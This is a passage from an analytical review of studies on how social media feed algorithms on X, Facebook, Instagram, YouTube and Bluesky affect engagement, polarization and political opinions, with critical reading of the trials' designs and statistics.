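The paper contains another possible explanation. Across the platform, the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies expressed values closer to Republicans' than to Democrats'. If X learns from everyone's behaviour, a Democrat who never replied to anyone might still see posts that Republicans had made popular. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by reducing the weight on replies for a random group of users and checking whether their feeds came to match their values better.

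Epstein and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with a feedback loop and say that future experiments must test it. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media, in an interview for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the party difference might instead come from a larger supply of right-wing posts, but that he didn't want to speculate too much. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper found that likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies, generally went to posts that matched people's values.

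### Wanting good news and clicking on bad

Researchers can also compare what people want with what they do by measuring both in the same session. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) showed Americans aged 18 to 24 a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and gave them one minute to scroll and respond as they normally would. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, giving more to the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed.

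The posts ranged from reliable news, fact-checks and science to conspiracy theories and strongly partisan pages. The 20 people in the final analysis gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but engaged with them no more than with low-quality ones. One participant recalled that liking a single conspiracy post had filled their feed with similar posts.

These results can't be used to estimate how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded the four eligible people who didn't show it. They also defined the gap broadly, counting anyone who engaged with a kind of low-quality post to which they had given at most one coin. Dividing ten coins evenly among eight posts would give each 1.25, so giving one coin is weak evidence of rejection. The instructions may also have widened the gap, since participants were told to react instinctively in the first task and plan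 an ideal feed in the second.

In a later interview, participants arranged up to 15 posts for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds favoured reliable sources and resembled a feed ranked by engagement less than random arrangements did. Their mix of political views was similar to that of the engagement-ranked feed, whereas the feeds in the Twitter simulation were more one-sided. People may be more open-minded than that simulation suggests, or they may choose a more balanced feed for somebody else than for themselves.

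### Whether to believe what people say

Kim and colleagues used imaginary people partly to discourage participants from giving answers that made them look good. The main objection to all research on stated preferences is that people give such answers. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists usually trust behaviour more than stated preferences, because what people say may not predict what they do, or may reflect what they think researchers want to hear.

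Some of the results are hard to explain as people trying to make themselves look good. People who wanted to seem fair-minded would presumably have said they didn't want posts attacking their political opponents, yet the feed built from their answers contained about as many of these attacks as the engagement-based feed. The values people reported to Epstein and colleagues also matched the accounts they followed and the posts they liked. This isn't conclusive, since people may also follow accounts and repost to make a good impression, but the answers clearly had some connection with behaviour.

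Milli and colleagues want platforms to keep using engagement but give more weight to stated preferences. They cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use survey answers in ranking and that doing so can make users more likely to stay. If people gave those answers only to look good, using them in ranking would probably not have this effect.

Ranking by values instead of individual posts might still produce one-sided feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents feeds that users can rerank by values they choose. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that people who saw only content aligned with their values would live in a "very scary and dark reality", though he guessed that many people do value variety. Michael Bernstein, senior author of the X study, also told Stanford HAI that feeds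 shouldn't show people only what they agree with.

### Labels and volunteers

Language models can misread sarcasm, pictures or jokes between friends. Random errors would usually make a real correlation look weaker, but systematic ones could create a false correlation, for example if a model labelled every angry post about crime as expressing "security". Milli and colleagues addressed this by using readers' own judgements for their main results and asking GPT-4 the same questions as a check. The two methods gave similar patterns, which is more reassuring than either result alone because readers' politics may bias their judgements, while GPT-4 misses some context that readers understand. Epstein and colleagues relied on a model to identify the values in posts, so their results depend more on its accuracy.

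All the feed data came from people willing to install a browser extension, which can't record what they see in a phone app. The Twitter participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a large national survey from 2020. Fifty-three per cent were under 35, compared with 33% in the survey. Milli and colleagues report that the main political effects held for both left-leaning and right-leaning participants, except that the algorithm's posts did not significantly improve left-leaning readers' view of their own side. The X study used quotas to get a more balanced sample, but quotas can't correct for every difference between people who install research software and people who don't.

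### Exposure and change

An audit measures what a feed shows and how people react at the time. When a participant told Milli and colleagues that a post made them feel worse about Republicans, the feeling might have lasted for months or disappeared by the next post. The researchers say that the short-term effects may not persist. Epstein and colleagues recorded people's values but didn't test whether the feed had changed them, so even a strong mismatch between the two wouldn't show that it had.

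The chronological baseline also becomes less useful over longer periods. People often follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and writers learn which posts get attention. If a man follows ten angry commentators because Twitter recommended them, their posts appear in both his feeds, and the audit counts their anger as his own choice. Milli and colleagues note that their study doesn't capture this influence, so the algorithm's total effect on what people see could be larger than the difference they measured.

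## Experiments that switch the feed algorithm on or off

An audit measures how people react to a feed on one day. Trials that randomly assign people to a ranked or a chronological feed can show whether weeks of use change those people. Because these trials test a whole feed at once, they can show that ranking matters but not which posts are responsible.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

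Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran the best-known trial with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and published it in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election. Users who agreed to take part either kept the ordinary ranked feed or saw the newest posts first. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the researchers also invited participants to complete five surveys and share records of their activity on the platforms and elsewhere online.

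The chronological feed made people use the platforms less. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the group with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American who used them that month, and the chronological group spent 37% more. Participants were therefore unusually heavy users, and the chronological feed cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 divided by 1.73 is 0.79). The 73% fall reported in the Tech Policy Press primer is a misreading of these figures.

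Switching off the ranking algorithm also changed what people saw. On Facebook, political content rose by 15.2%, from 13.5% of the feed to about 15.6%. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from 2.6% to about 4.4%, while uncivil posts fell by 43%, from 3.2% to about 1.8%. Participants also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The changes on Instagram were smaller, and uncivil posts there did not decrease. Facebook's algorithm had therefore been showing people more uncivil posts, much as Twitter's showed more angry ones in Milli and colleagues' audit, but also less content from untrustworthy sources.

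Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge. Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed reshared posts, which cut the political news people saw by more than half and slightly reduced their knowledge of the news, but did not detectably change their opinions. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

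### How large an effect the trial could have missed

"No detectable change" means little unless we know how small a change the researchers could detect. Cunningham (2023) calculated this for the three Meta experiments in a blog post. The estimated effect on affective polarization in each was less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size. That is precise by the standards of such research, but the margin is about as large as the average yearly growth in affective polarization in the United States, which rose by only about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or a little under 0.03 a year.

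Suppose feeds had caused all of that growth at a steady rate, and that a different feed would reverse it at the same rate. Participants had used their assigned feeds for about six weeks, on average, when they answered the polarization questions. In that time we would expect a change of about 0.003 standard deviations, which is roughly a tenth of the margin of error and too small for the trial to detect.

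Cunningham adds that the experiments changed the feeds of individual participants but not those of their friends and families, and that Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before they began. He guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure. Milli and colleagues also note that even in a chronological feed, participants read posts by people who are writing for the algorithm.

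Even so, Cunningham doubts that social media explains most of the growth in polarization. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries show no consistent increase. The Meta experiments are good evidence against a large, quick effect on hostility between parties, but they provide little evidence about a slow one.

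Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that the trial might have been too short, that people get information from many other sources, or that the platforms had already existed for a long time. If the last explanation is right, the feed may have changed these users' attitudes years before the trial.

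### Meta's emergency changes

Meta changed the ranked feed while Guess and colleagues were using it as their comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

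A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could matter. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to a 68.8% rise from the ranked feed to the chronological one. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 59. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the trial, the ordinary ranking would have shown 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. That would be 22% fewer untrustworthy posts than in the chronological feed, instead of 41% fewer.

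The size of the correction is uncertain. The changes came nearly six weeks into the trial, which reduces the correction, but a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of their effect, which would increase it. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted every post by a user with two or more reports.

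Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports the original authors' reply. They agreed that their results apply only to the ranking Facebook used at the time, but maintained that their overall conclusions still hold. They also noted that they had warned in the paper that a different ranking might have given different results. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

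The dispute affects the findings on content more than those on attitudes, because the average survey answer dates from early November, when the emergency changes had been in force for only a few days. Still, those changes made the ranked feed more cautious than usual for part of the trial, which could have hidden some of the effect of ordinary ranking.

It also shows a weakness in studies that depend on a platform's cooperation. Meta could reject designs only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the lead academics took no money from it and had the final say over the text. But Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission". University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) repeats this judgement and notes that Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so the 2020 figures may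 not reflect what Americans see on Facebook now.

### Seven weeks on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that didn't need X's permission, because X lets anyone choose between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. In July 2023, the researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they normally used. About 76% used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. After seven weeks, 4,965 people answered a second survey.

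This amounts to two experiments. One switched the algorithm on for some of the people who began on the chronological feed, and the other switched it off for some of the people who began on the algorithmic feed. Everyone else stayed on the feed they began with. The Meta trial tested only switching the algorithm off.

Switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an index of opinions about policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of 0.12 would take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. As part of this shift, participants gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable,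 and their views on the war in Ukraine moved closer to the Kremlin's.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and the index of opinions moved by 0.02, if anything in a conservative direction. Partisanship, affective polarization and well-being did not change significantly in either experiment.

The averages for the four groups make the pattern easier to see.

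| Began on | Assigned to | Priorities shared with Republicans | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The three groups that had used the algorithm, before or during the trial, look similar. Only the people who started on the chronological feed and stayed on it differ. Seven weeks of the algorithmic feed brought those who switched from the chronological feed to about the same level as people who had used the algorithm all along.

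The direction of the shift fits what the algorithm showed people. A browser extension collected the first 100 posts from each feed for some participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts by political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%) and fewer by news organisations (11.3% versus 26.7%). Liberal posts were only slightly more common in the algorithmic feed.

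Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents and little among Democrats, although the sample is too small to be sure. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever is most engaging, which in this setting happened to be conservative content. In another country, or with other popular accounts, the same kind of ranking might push opinions the other way. The trial also took place a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump, and X has changed its ranking repeatedly since.

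### Why switching off does not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. For example, a woman who has used only the chronological feed might get 15 of every 100 posts from conservative accounts. When she switches to For You, the algorithm shows her posts by people she doesn't follow, including conservative activists, and she follows the people whose posts she likes. If she later goes back to the chronological feed, she still follows them, so perhaps 24 of every 100 posts now come from conservative accounts.

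The two numbers in this example match the trial's estimates. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account by the end. The researchers also checked what participants would see if they opened the chronological feed. For those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. There was no such difference before the trial. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

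An "off" experiment therefore compares two groups of people who already follow the accounts that the algorithm introduced to them. Call the part of the algorithm's effect that stays behind F, and the part that depends on what it is showing at the moment R. Then

effect of switching on = F + R

effect of switching off = −R

If R is close to zero, the "off" experiment will show no effect, however large F is. The figures from X fit this case. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions by 0.12 and switching it off moved them by 0.02. If both sets of users respond to the algorithm in the same way, R would be −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, and F would be 0.14.

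Nearly everyone in the Meta trial had presumably used the ranked feed for years, so the trial measured something like R for Facebook and Instagram. Its result is compatible with either no lasting effect of the feed or a considerable effect that had already happened. Only an experiment that switched the ranked feed on for Facebook users who had never had one could distinguish the two, and such users must be very hard to find.

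New follows may not account for all of F. Someone who came to distrust the Trump investigations in August might still distrust them in September even if she had followed nobody new, because opinions can persist after the posts that shaped them are gone. Gauthier and colleagues randomised the feed but not the follows, so they can show that the algorithm changed both follows and opinions, but not that one change caused the other. They say only that the follows help to explain the asymmetry.

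They also look for support in trials that paid people to leave Facebook, but these trials provide only weak support. Leaving removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm, so if follows carry the effect, it should change people's politics even though switching to a chronological feed does not. They cite a 2018 trial in which leaving reduced political polarization, a result Cunningham had already questioned. Much of the reduction came from a question about whether people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, which leaving Facebook would obviously affect. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant, and neither of the trial's two measures of affective polarization changed significantly. A 2020 trial found that leaving reduced support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold set in advance.

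### Who began on the chronological feed

The finding that the algorithm changed opinions comes from 1,206 people, of whom 580 switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed off it. The other 3,759 participants began on the algorithmic feed. The estimated effect of turning the algorithm on is therefore much less precise than that of turning it off, and the real shift in opinions could be anywhere from a third of the reported size to nearly twice that size. The evidence on which accounts people followed comes from even fewer people, because only some participants shared their account names.

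The asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off looks fairly secure. If switching it off fully reversed the effect of switching it on, opinions should have moved by −0.12. The reported p-value implies a margin of error around the "off" estimate of about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a full reversal.

The two sets of users may also be different kinds of people. X users have to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were slightly older, more often white, more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each set to resemble the other and got similar results, but they couldn't adjust for traits they did not measure. For example, people who like to control what they read might both pick the chronological feed and react more strongly when switched to an algorithmic one.

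Many of the 1,206 users had probably used the ranked feed before and left it, since Twitter introduced it in 2016 and X made it the default. The trial may therefore have measured the effect of returning to the algorithm more often than the effect of using it for the first time. This doesn't undermine the result for these users, but it complicates the explanation of persistence, because the accounts they had followed on earlier visits should still have been in their feeds.

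Some participants did not stay on their assigned feed. In the full sample, 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time, and data from the browser extension showed 89% of its users on the right feed. Gauthier and colleagues compared people by the feed they had been assigned, regardless of which one they used. This preserves the randomization, though the measured effect is usually smaller when some people ignore their assignment. A separate estimate for those who complied gave similar results.

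More than a fifth of participants dropped out before the second survey, at almost identical rates for the two assigned feeds (21.9% and 21.7%). People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%). If liberals who disliked the algorithmic feed had been especially likely to quit, the remaining group would have looked more conservative without anyone changing their mind. The researchers calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted their estimates and concluded that it did not explain the results.

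### Partisan recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that imitates YouTube and changed its recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. Some participants got recommendations designed to create a "filter bubble", in which everything matches the viewer's opinions, or a "rabbit hole", in which one video leads to more extreme ones.

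*Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from the University of Pennsylvania, found that more partisan recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and answered questions about their views right afterward, when any quick persuasive effect should have been visible. The result counts against the popular idea that a single evening of watching slanted videos makes someone an extremist.

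The experiment provides much less evidence about the effects of months of use. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation requires time for people to find new accounts, follow them and read them day after day, which a 23-minute session on an unfamiliar website does not allow.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can control the ranking completely and know that no company has changed it during the experiment. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady et al., *Nature*, May 2026) used this control to compare three feeds over eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky.

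The first of three feeds ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Meta, and the second was chronological. The researchers designed the third, which they called "diversified extremity", to limit the influence of a small number of extreme users. It gave less prominence to people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* explains that this feed did not try to balance political views, despite its name.

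Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed showed up to 79% more moral outrage and 57% more political content after the election, and 13% to 17% more toxic content. People who used it came to believe that others felt more hostility towards the opposing party. They also became worse at judging how acceptable other users found toxic political posts, though not in the way the researchers expected.

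Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports no significant effect on what participants posted, liked or shared. Only 13.6% of participants engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% accounted for three quarters of that engagement, so an average over all participants could easily miss a change among the few who did. An exploratory analysis also found no detectable change in how extreme participants' positions on issues were.

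The Bluesky result is compatible with the one from X. Brady and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects of 0.20 standard deviations, and the shift in opinions on X was only 0.12, so they could have missed a shift of that size. They also measured how extreme people's opinions were, while Gauthier and colleagues measured which way opinions leaned. If a feed moved everyone slightly to the right, conservatives would become more extreme and liberals less so, and the average extremity might stay the same. Finally, Bluesky's users lean left, so its most engaging political posts are probably different from those on X.

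The diversified feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and its users judged more accurately what others found acceptable. After the election, they also enjoyed Bluesky more, although they rated the individual posts as slightly less enjoyable. The diversified feed did not significantly reduce the hostility they perceived between the parties.

### Which levels moved

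Sorting the results by level of effect makes the trials look less contradictory.

| Trial | Attention and behaviour | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, algorithm off | Less time and engagement | No detectable change |
| X, algorithm on | More engagement, new accounts followed | More conservative on policy and news |
| X, algorithm off | No significant change | No detectable change |
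| YouTube copy, more partisan recommendations | Different videos watched | No detectable polarization |
| Bluesky, engagement-based instead of chronological | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | Others seemed more hostile; no detectable change in own positions |

One trial changed opinions about current events, and another changed beliefs about other people. None of the trials that compared ranked and chronological feeds changed affective polarization, although Piccardi and colleagues did shift it on X by ranking particular kinds of hostile post higher or lower. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues. No trial of this kind has run long enough to test this.

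The reported results include no choices from a neutral menu and no values questionnaire, so they do not measure preferences or values. The follows on X come closest to evidence of a new preference, because people chose these accounts themselves and then kept them. But people can only follow accounts they have come across. Some of the new followers may already have liked conservative activists and simply found these accounts through the algorithm, while others may have come to like them after weeks of reading their posts. The list of accounts they follow would look the same in both cases.

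## Experiments that rerank posts by content

Switching off a ranking algorithm changes many things in a feed at once. In the Meta trial, Facebook's chronological feed had more political posts but fewer uncivil ones, and the effects of these two changes may have partly cancelled each other out. A reranking experiment leaves the platform's algorithm running and moves only one kind of post, such as attacks on the other party. If people who see fewer attacks then feel differently from people who see the usual number, the attacks are the most likely cause.

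### Emotional contagion on Facebook

In an early experiment that caused a scandal, Facebook varied how many emotional posts from friends appeared in the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. A program labelled posts as positive or negative by the words in them. Facebook withheld some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another, and withheld posts at random from comparison groups.

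People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Withholding negative posts had the opposite effect. None of the effects exceeded about 0.02 standard deviations, and Facebook could detect them only because the experiment was so large. The experiment also measured only the words people posted, which may not reflect their moods. Someone whose friends seem to be having a bad week may not mention a promotion but still be just as pleased about it.

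Facebook had not asked the users for permission, but the paper counted their acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. Critics replied that nobody who accepts such a policy expects the company to try to change how they feel, and that users had no way to opt out. Defenders argued that companies alter feeds every day to see what people click on, and that it made no sense to object only when one of them published its results. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it could equally support asking for consent more often. The journal later printed an editorial expression of concern about consent and opting out.

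### Reranking with a browser extension

Jeffrey Hancock, one of the three authors, later worked on an experiment on X that did not need the company's help and whose participants had all consented. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) first described it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published a revised version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

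Participants installed a browser extension. When they opened their For You feed on X, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server before displaying them. A language model scored the political posts, the server reordered the feed, and the extension displayed the result on the ordinary X page. This added about three seconds when the feed first opened. The control groups had the same delay, so it couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

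A browser extension can't change what people see in phone apps, where they do most of their scrolling. It can rerank only the posts that the platform's algorithm has selected, unless the researchers add others. As in the Meta trials, the feeds of participants' friends also stay the same.

### Moving hostile political posts up or down

The language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged any post with at least four of them. Before the researchers changed anything, 32% of the posts participants saw were political. The model flagged about a third of these, or 10.6% of the whole feed.

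The 1,256 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, each took part for ten days in the summer of 2024. Researchers recorded their ordinary behaviour for the first three days. For the next seven, one experiment moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds. A parallel experiment inserted flagged posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds kept their original order. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed and in a longer survey afterwards.

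| Compared with the control group | Flagged posts moved down | Flagged posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Flagged posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

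Each estimate of warmth is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first, +2.11, runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice as large. But warmth moved in the predicted direction in both experiments and in both kinds of survey, which would be unlikely if there were no effect. The *Science* version reports no detectable difference between the parties. The change in warmth lasted longer than the effects on anger and sadness, which were no longer significant in the survey afterwards. Calm and excitement did not change.

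The two effects on warmth are about the same size, even though moving flagged posts down changed the feed more than adding them did. Based on the 10.6% starting point, moving them down cut their share of the feed by nearly 10 percentage points, while adding them raised it by only about 2.5. Each added post may have had more effect because the added posts agreed with the participant's politics, and so presumably attacked the other side, while the posts moved down could come from anyone. Or the estimates may be too rough to compare.

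It is also not certain that the posts' hostility caused the effect. All the flagged posts were political, so moving them down would have cut the political share of the feed from about 32% to about 25%. People might have felt warmer towards the other party just because they were thinking less about politics. To check this, researchers would need a third group in which the extension moved down the same number of civil political posts.

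Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement in the 2024 version, but their figures don't really support their conclusion that any effect was probably small. When flagged posts moved down, people liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These relative differences of 16% and 38% could be due to chance, but a platform would care about losses of that size if they were real. In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts. On this evidence, engagement-based ranking may promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes political posts in general.

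### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which compared five ways of making a feed less divisive. Three were winning designs from a competition Jonathan Stray ran for alternative algorithms, and two were the organisers' own. The researchers' extension changed the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. To recruit them, the researchers contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000. Many who installed the extension removed it within a week.

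Two of the rankings only reordered posts and comments. Both used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the experiment, to find "bridging" qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second also penalized insults, moral outrage and similar features. Suppose Post A scores 0.6 for bridging and 0.5 for toxicity, while Post B scores 0.4 and 0. The first ranking puts A on top. The second subtracts half the toxicity score, which leaves A with 0.35 and B with 0.4, so it puts B on top.

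The other three rankings added or replaced posts. The table gives each ranking's effect in standard deviations. A negative number in the last column means people reported worse experiences on the platforms.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Bridging posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042 | −0.016 |
| Political posts replaced with ones that challenge stereotypes, such as a conservative praising a Democrat | −0.020 | −0.064 |
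| Political posts replaced with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| News added from 95 reliable outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| All five combined | −0.027 | −0.038 |

Only the second and last rankings reduced polarization significantly, and the experiment was too small to establish that they worked better than the others. The combined effect on polarization is significant at the usual 5% level, with a p-value of roughly 0.02. But Stray and colleagues had planned to examine ten main outcomes, and with that many, one is fairly likely to pass the 5% test by chance. After a strict correction for this, only the combined effect on experience would remain significant, so the evidence that the new feeds made people's time online slightly worse is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

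For the experience index, people reported whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something upsetting or bad for the world. The two rankings that did worst on it both added posts from accounts people didn't follow. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post announcing the results, adds that the team had not tested the rankings on users beforehand, and that more news about the other side may just be depressing. Well-being, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not change, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

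Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 on Reddit (about 11%), and rose by 0.32 on X (about 11%). These fractions of a minute are sizable percentages because the extension recorded only about 5.5 minutes of use a day on Facebook, 3 on X and less than 2 on Reddit.

Stray and colleagues present these as averages for all five rankings, but they match the estimates for the two bridging rankings almost exactly. A simple average of all five gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The published figures may therefore describe only the two bridging rankings. One of the other three, which chose posts likely to interest both parties, cut time on X by half a minute. The results seem to show that a less divisive feed need not drive people away from X, but not that it generally keeps them there longer.

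### Comparing the two effects

Stray and colleagues also report that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 points, which they call similar to the 2.1 points in the X experiment. But the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues report is the change in warmth towards the other party alone, while the gap can also shrink because people cool towards their own. In Stray and colleagues' larger experiment, warming towards the other party and cooling towards one's own each accounted for about half of the change, though neither was significant separately. On that rough split, warmth towards the other party rose by about 0.7 points, a third of the effect on X.

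Several differences in design could explain this. The X experiment admitted only people who had a reasonable amount of politics in their feeds, and asked them to use X every day and only through the browser. They averaged 44 minutes a day on it. The larger experiment included people who mostly scrolled on phones, where their feeds were unchanged. Its rankings mostly promoted good posts, while the X experiment removed nine tenths of the exposure to bad ones. The X survey also came a day after the treatment ended, when any effect should have had little time to fade.

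The larger experiment is a better guide to lasting effects, though less so than its six-month length suggests. Its estimate combines a survey before the election, which had 5,700 responses, with a final one in January, which had 3,739. At the time of the earlier survey, the bridging rankings had been running for about eight weeks. The other three rankings had been running for about four weeks on X and Reddit, and for only one or two on Facebook.

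Piccardi and colleagues equate the effect of moving hostile posts down with about three years' growth in polarization, and Stray and colleagues equate theirs with about two and a half. That growth has been slow, so a few years of it is a small change. Participants in the larger experiment rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other, and a change of 1.5 points leaves more than 96% of that gap. An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is also about the size that Cunningham calculated the Meta trials could have missed, so it doesn't contradict the trials' finding of no detectable change. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because it would reach phones and people would also see calmer posts from their friends. Politicians and journalists might change what they write, too. This is plausible, but no experiment on individual users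 can test it.

### Feeds ranked by values that users choose

In both experiments, researchers decided which posts were good for people, but users can also decide for themselves. In the system that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user sets a slider for each value, from −1 (less of this) to 1 (more of this), and the system multiplies each score by its slider and adds the results. If someone sets tradition to 1 and power to −1, a post that scores 3 for tradition and 4 for power gets a total of −1 and sinks towards the bottom.

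In the first test, 141 users of X saw two unlabelled lists of posts from their own feeds, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They identified the value-ranked list in 76% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised a feed ranked by caring 90% of the time, but did no better than chance with one ranked by avoiding upsetting others.

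In the second test, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to tell the feed they had designed from X's. They succeeded 63% of the time overall, 73% if they had moved one slider and 62% if they had moved more than one. Assuming that people who didn't recognise their feed guessed, and guessed right half the time, participants recognised theirs in only about 27% of trials. People who can't tell the two feeds apart have less control than the sliders appear to give them.

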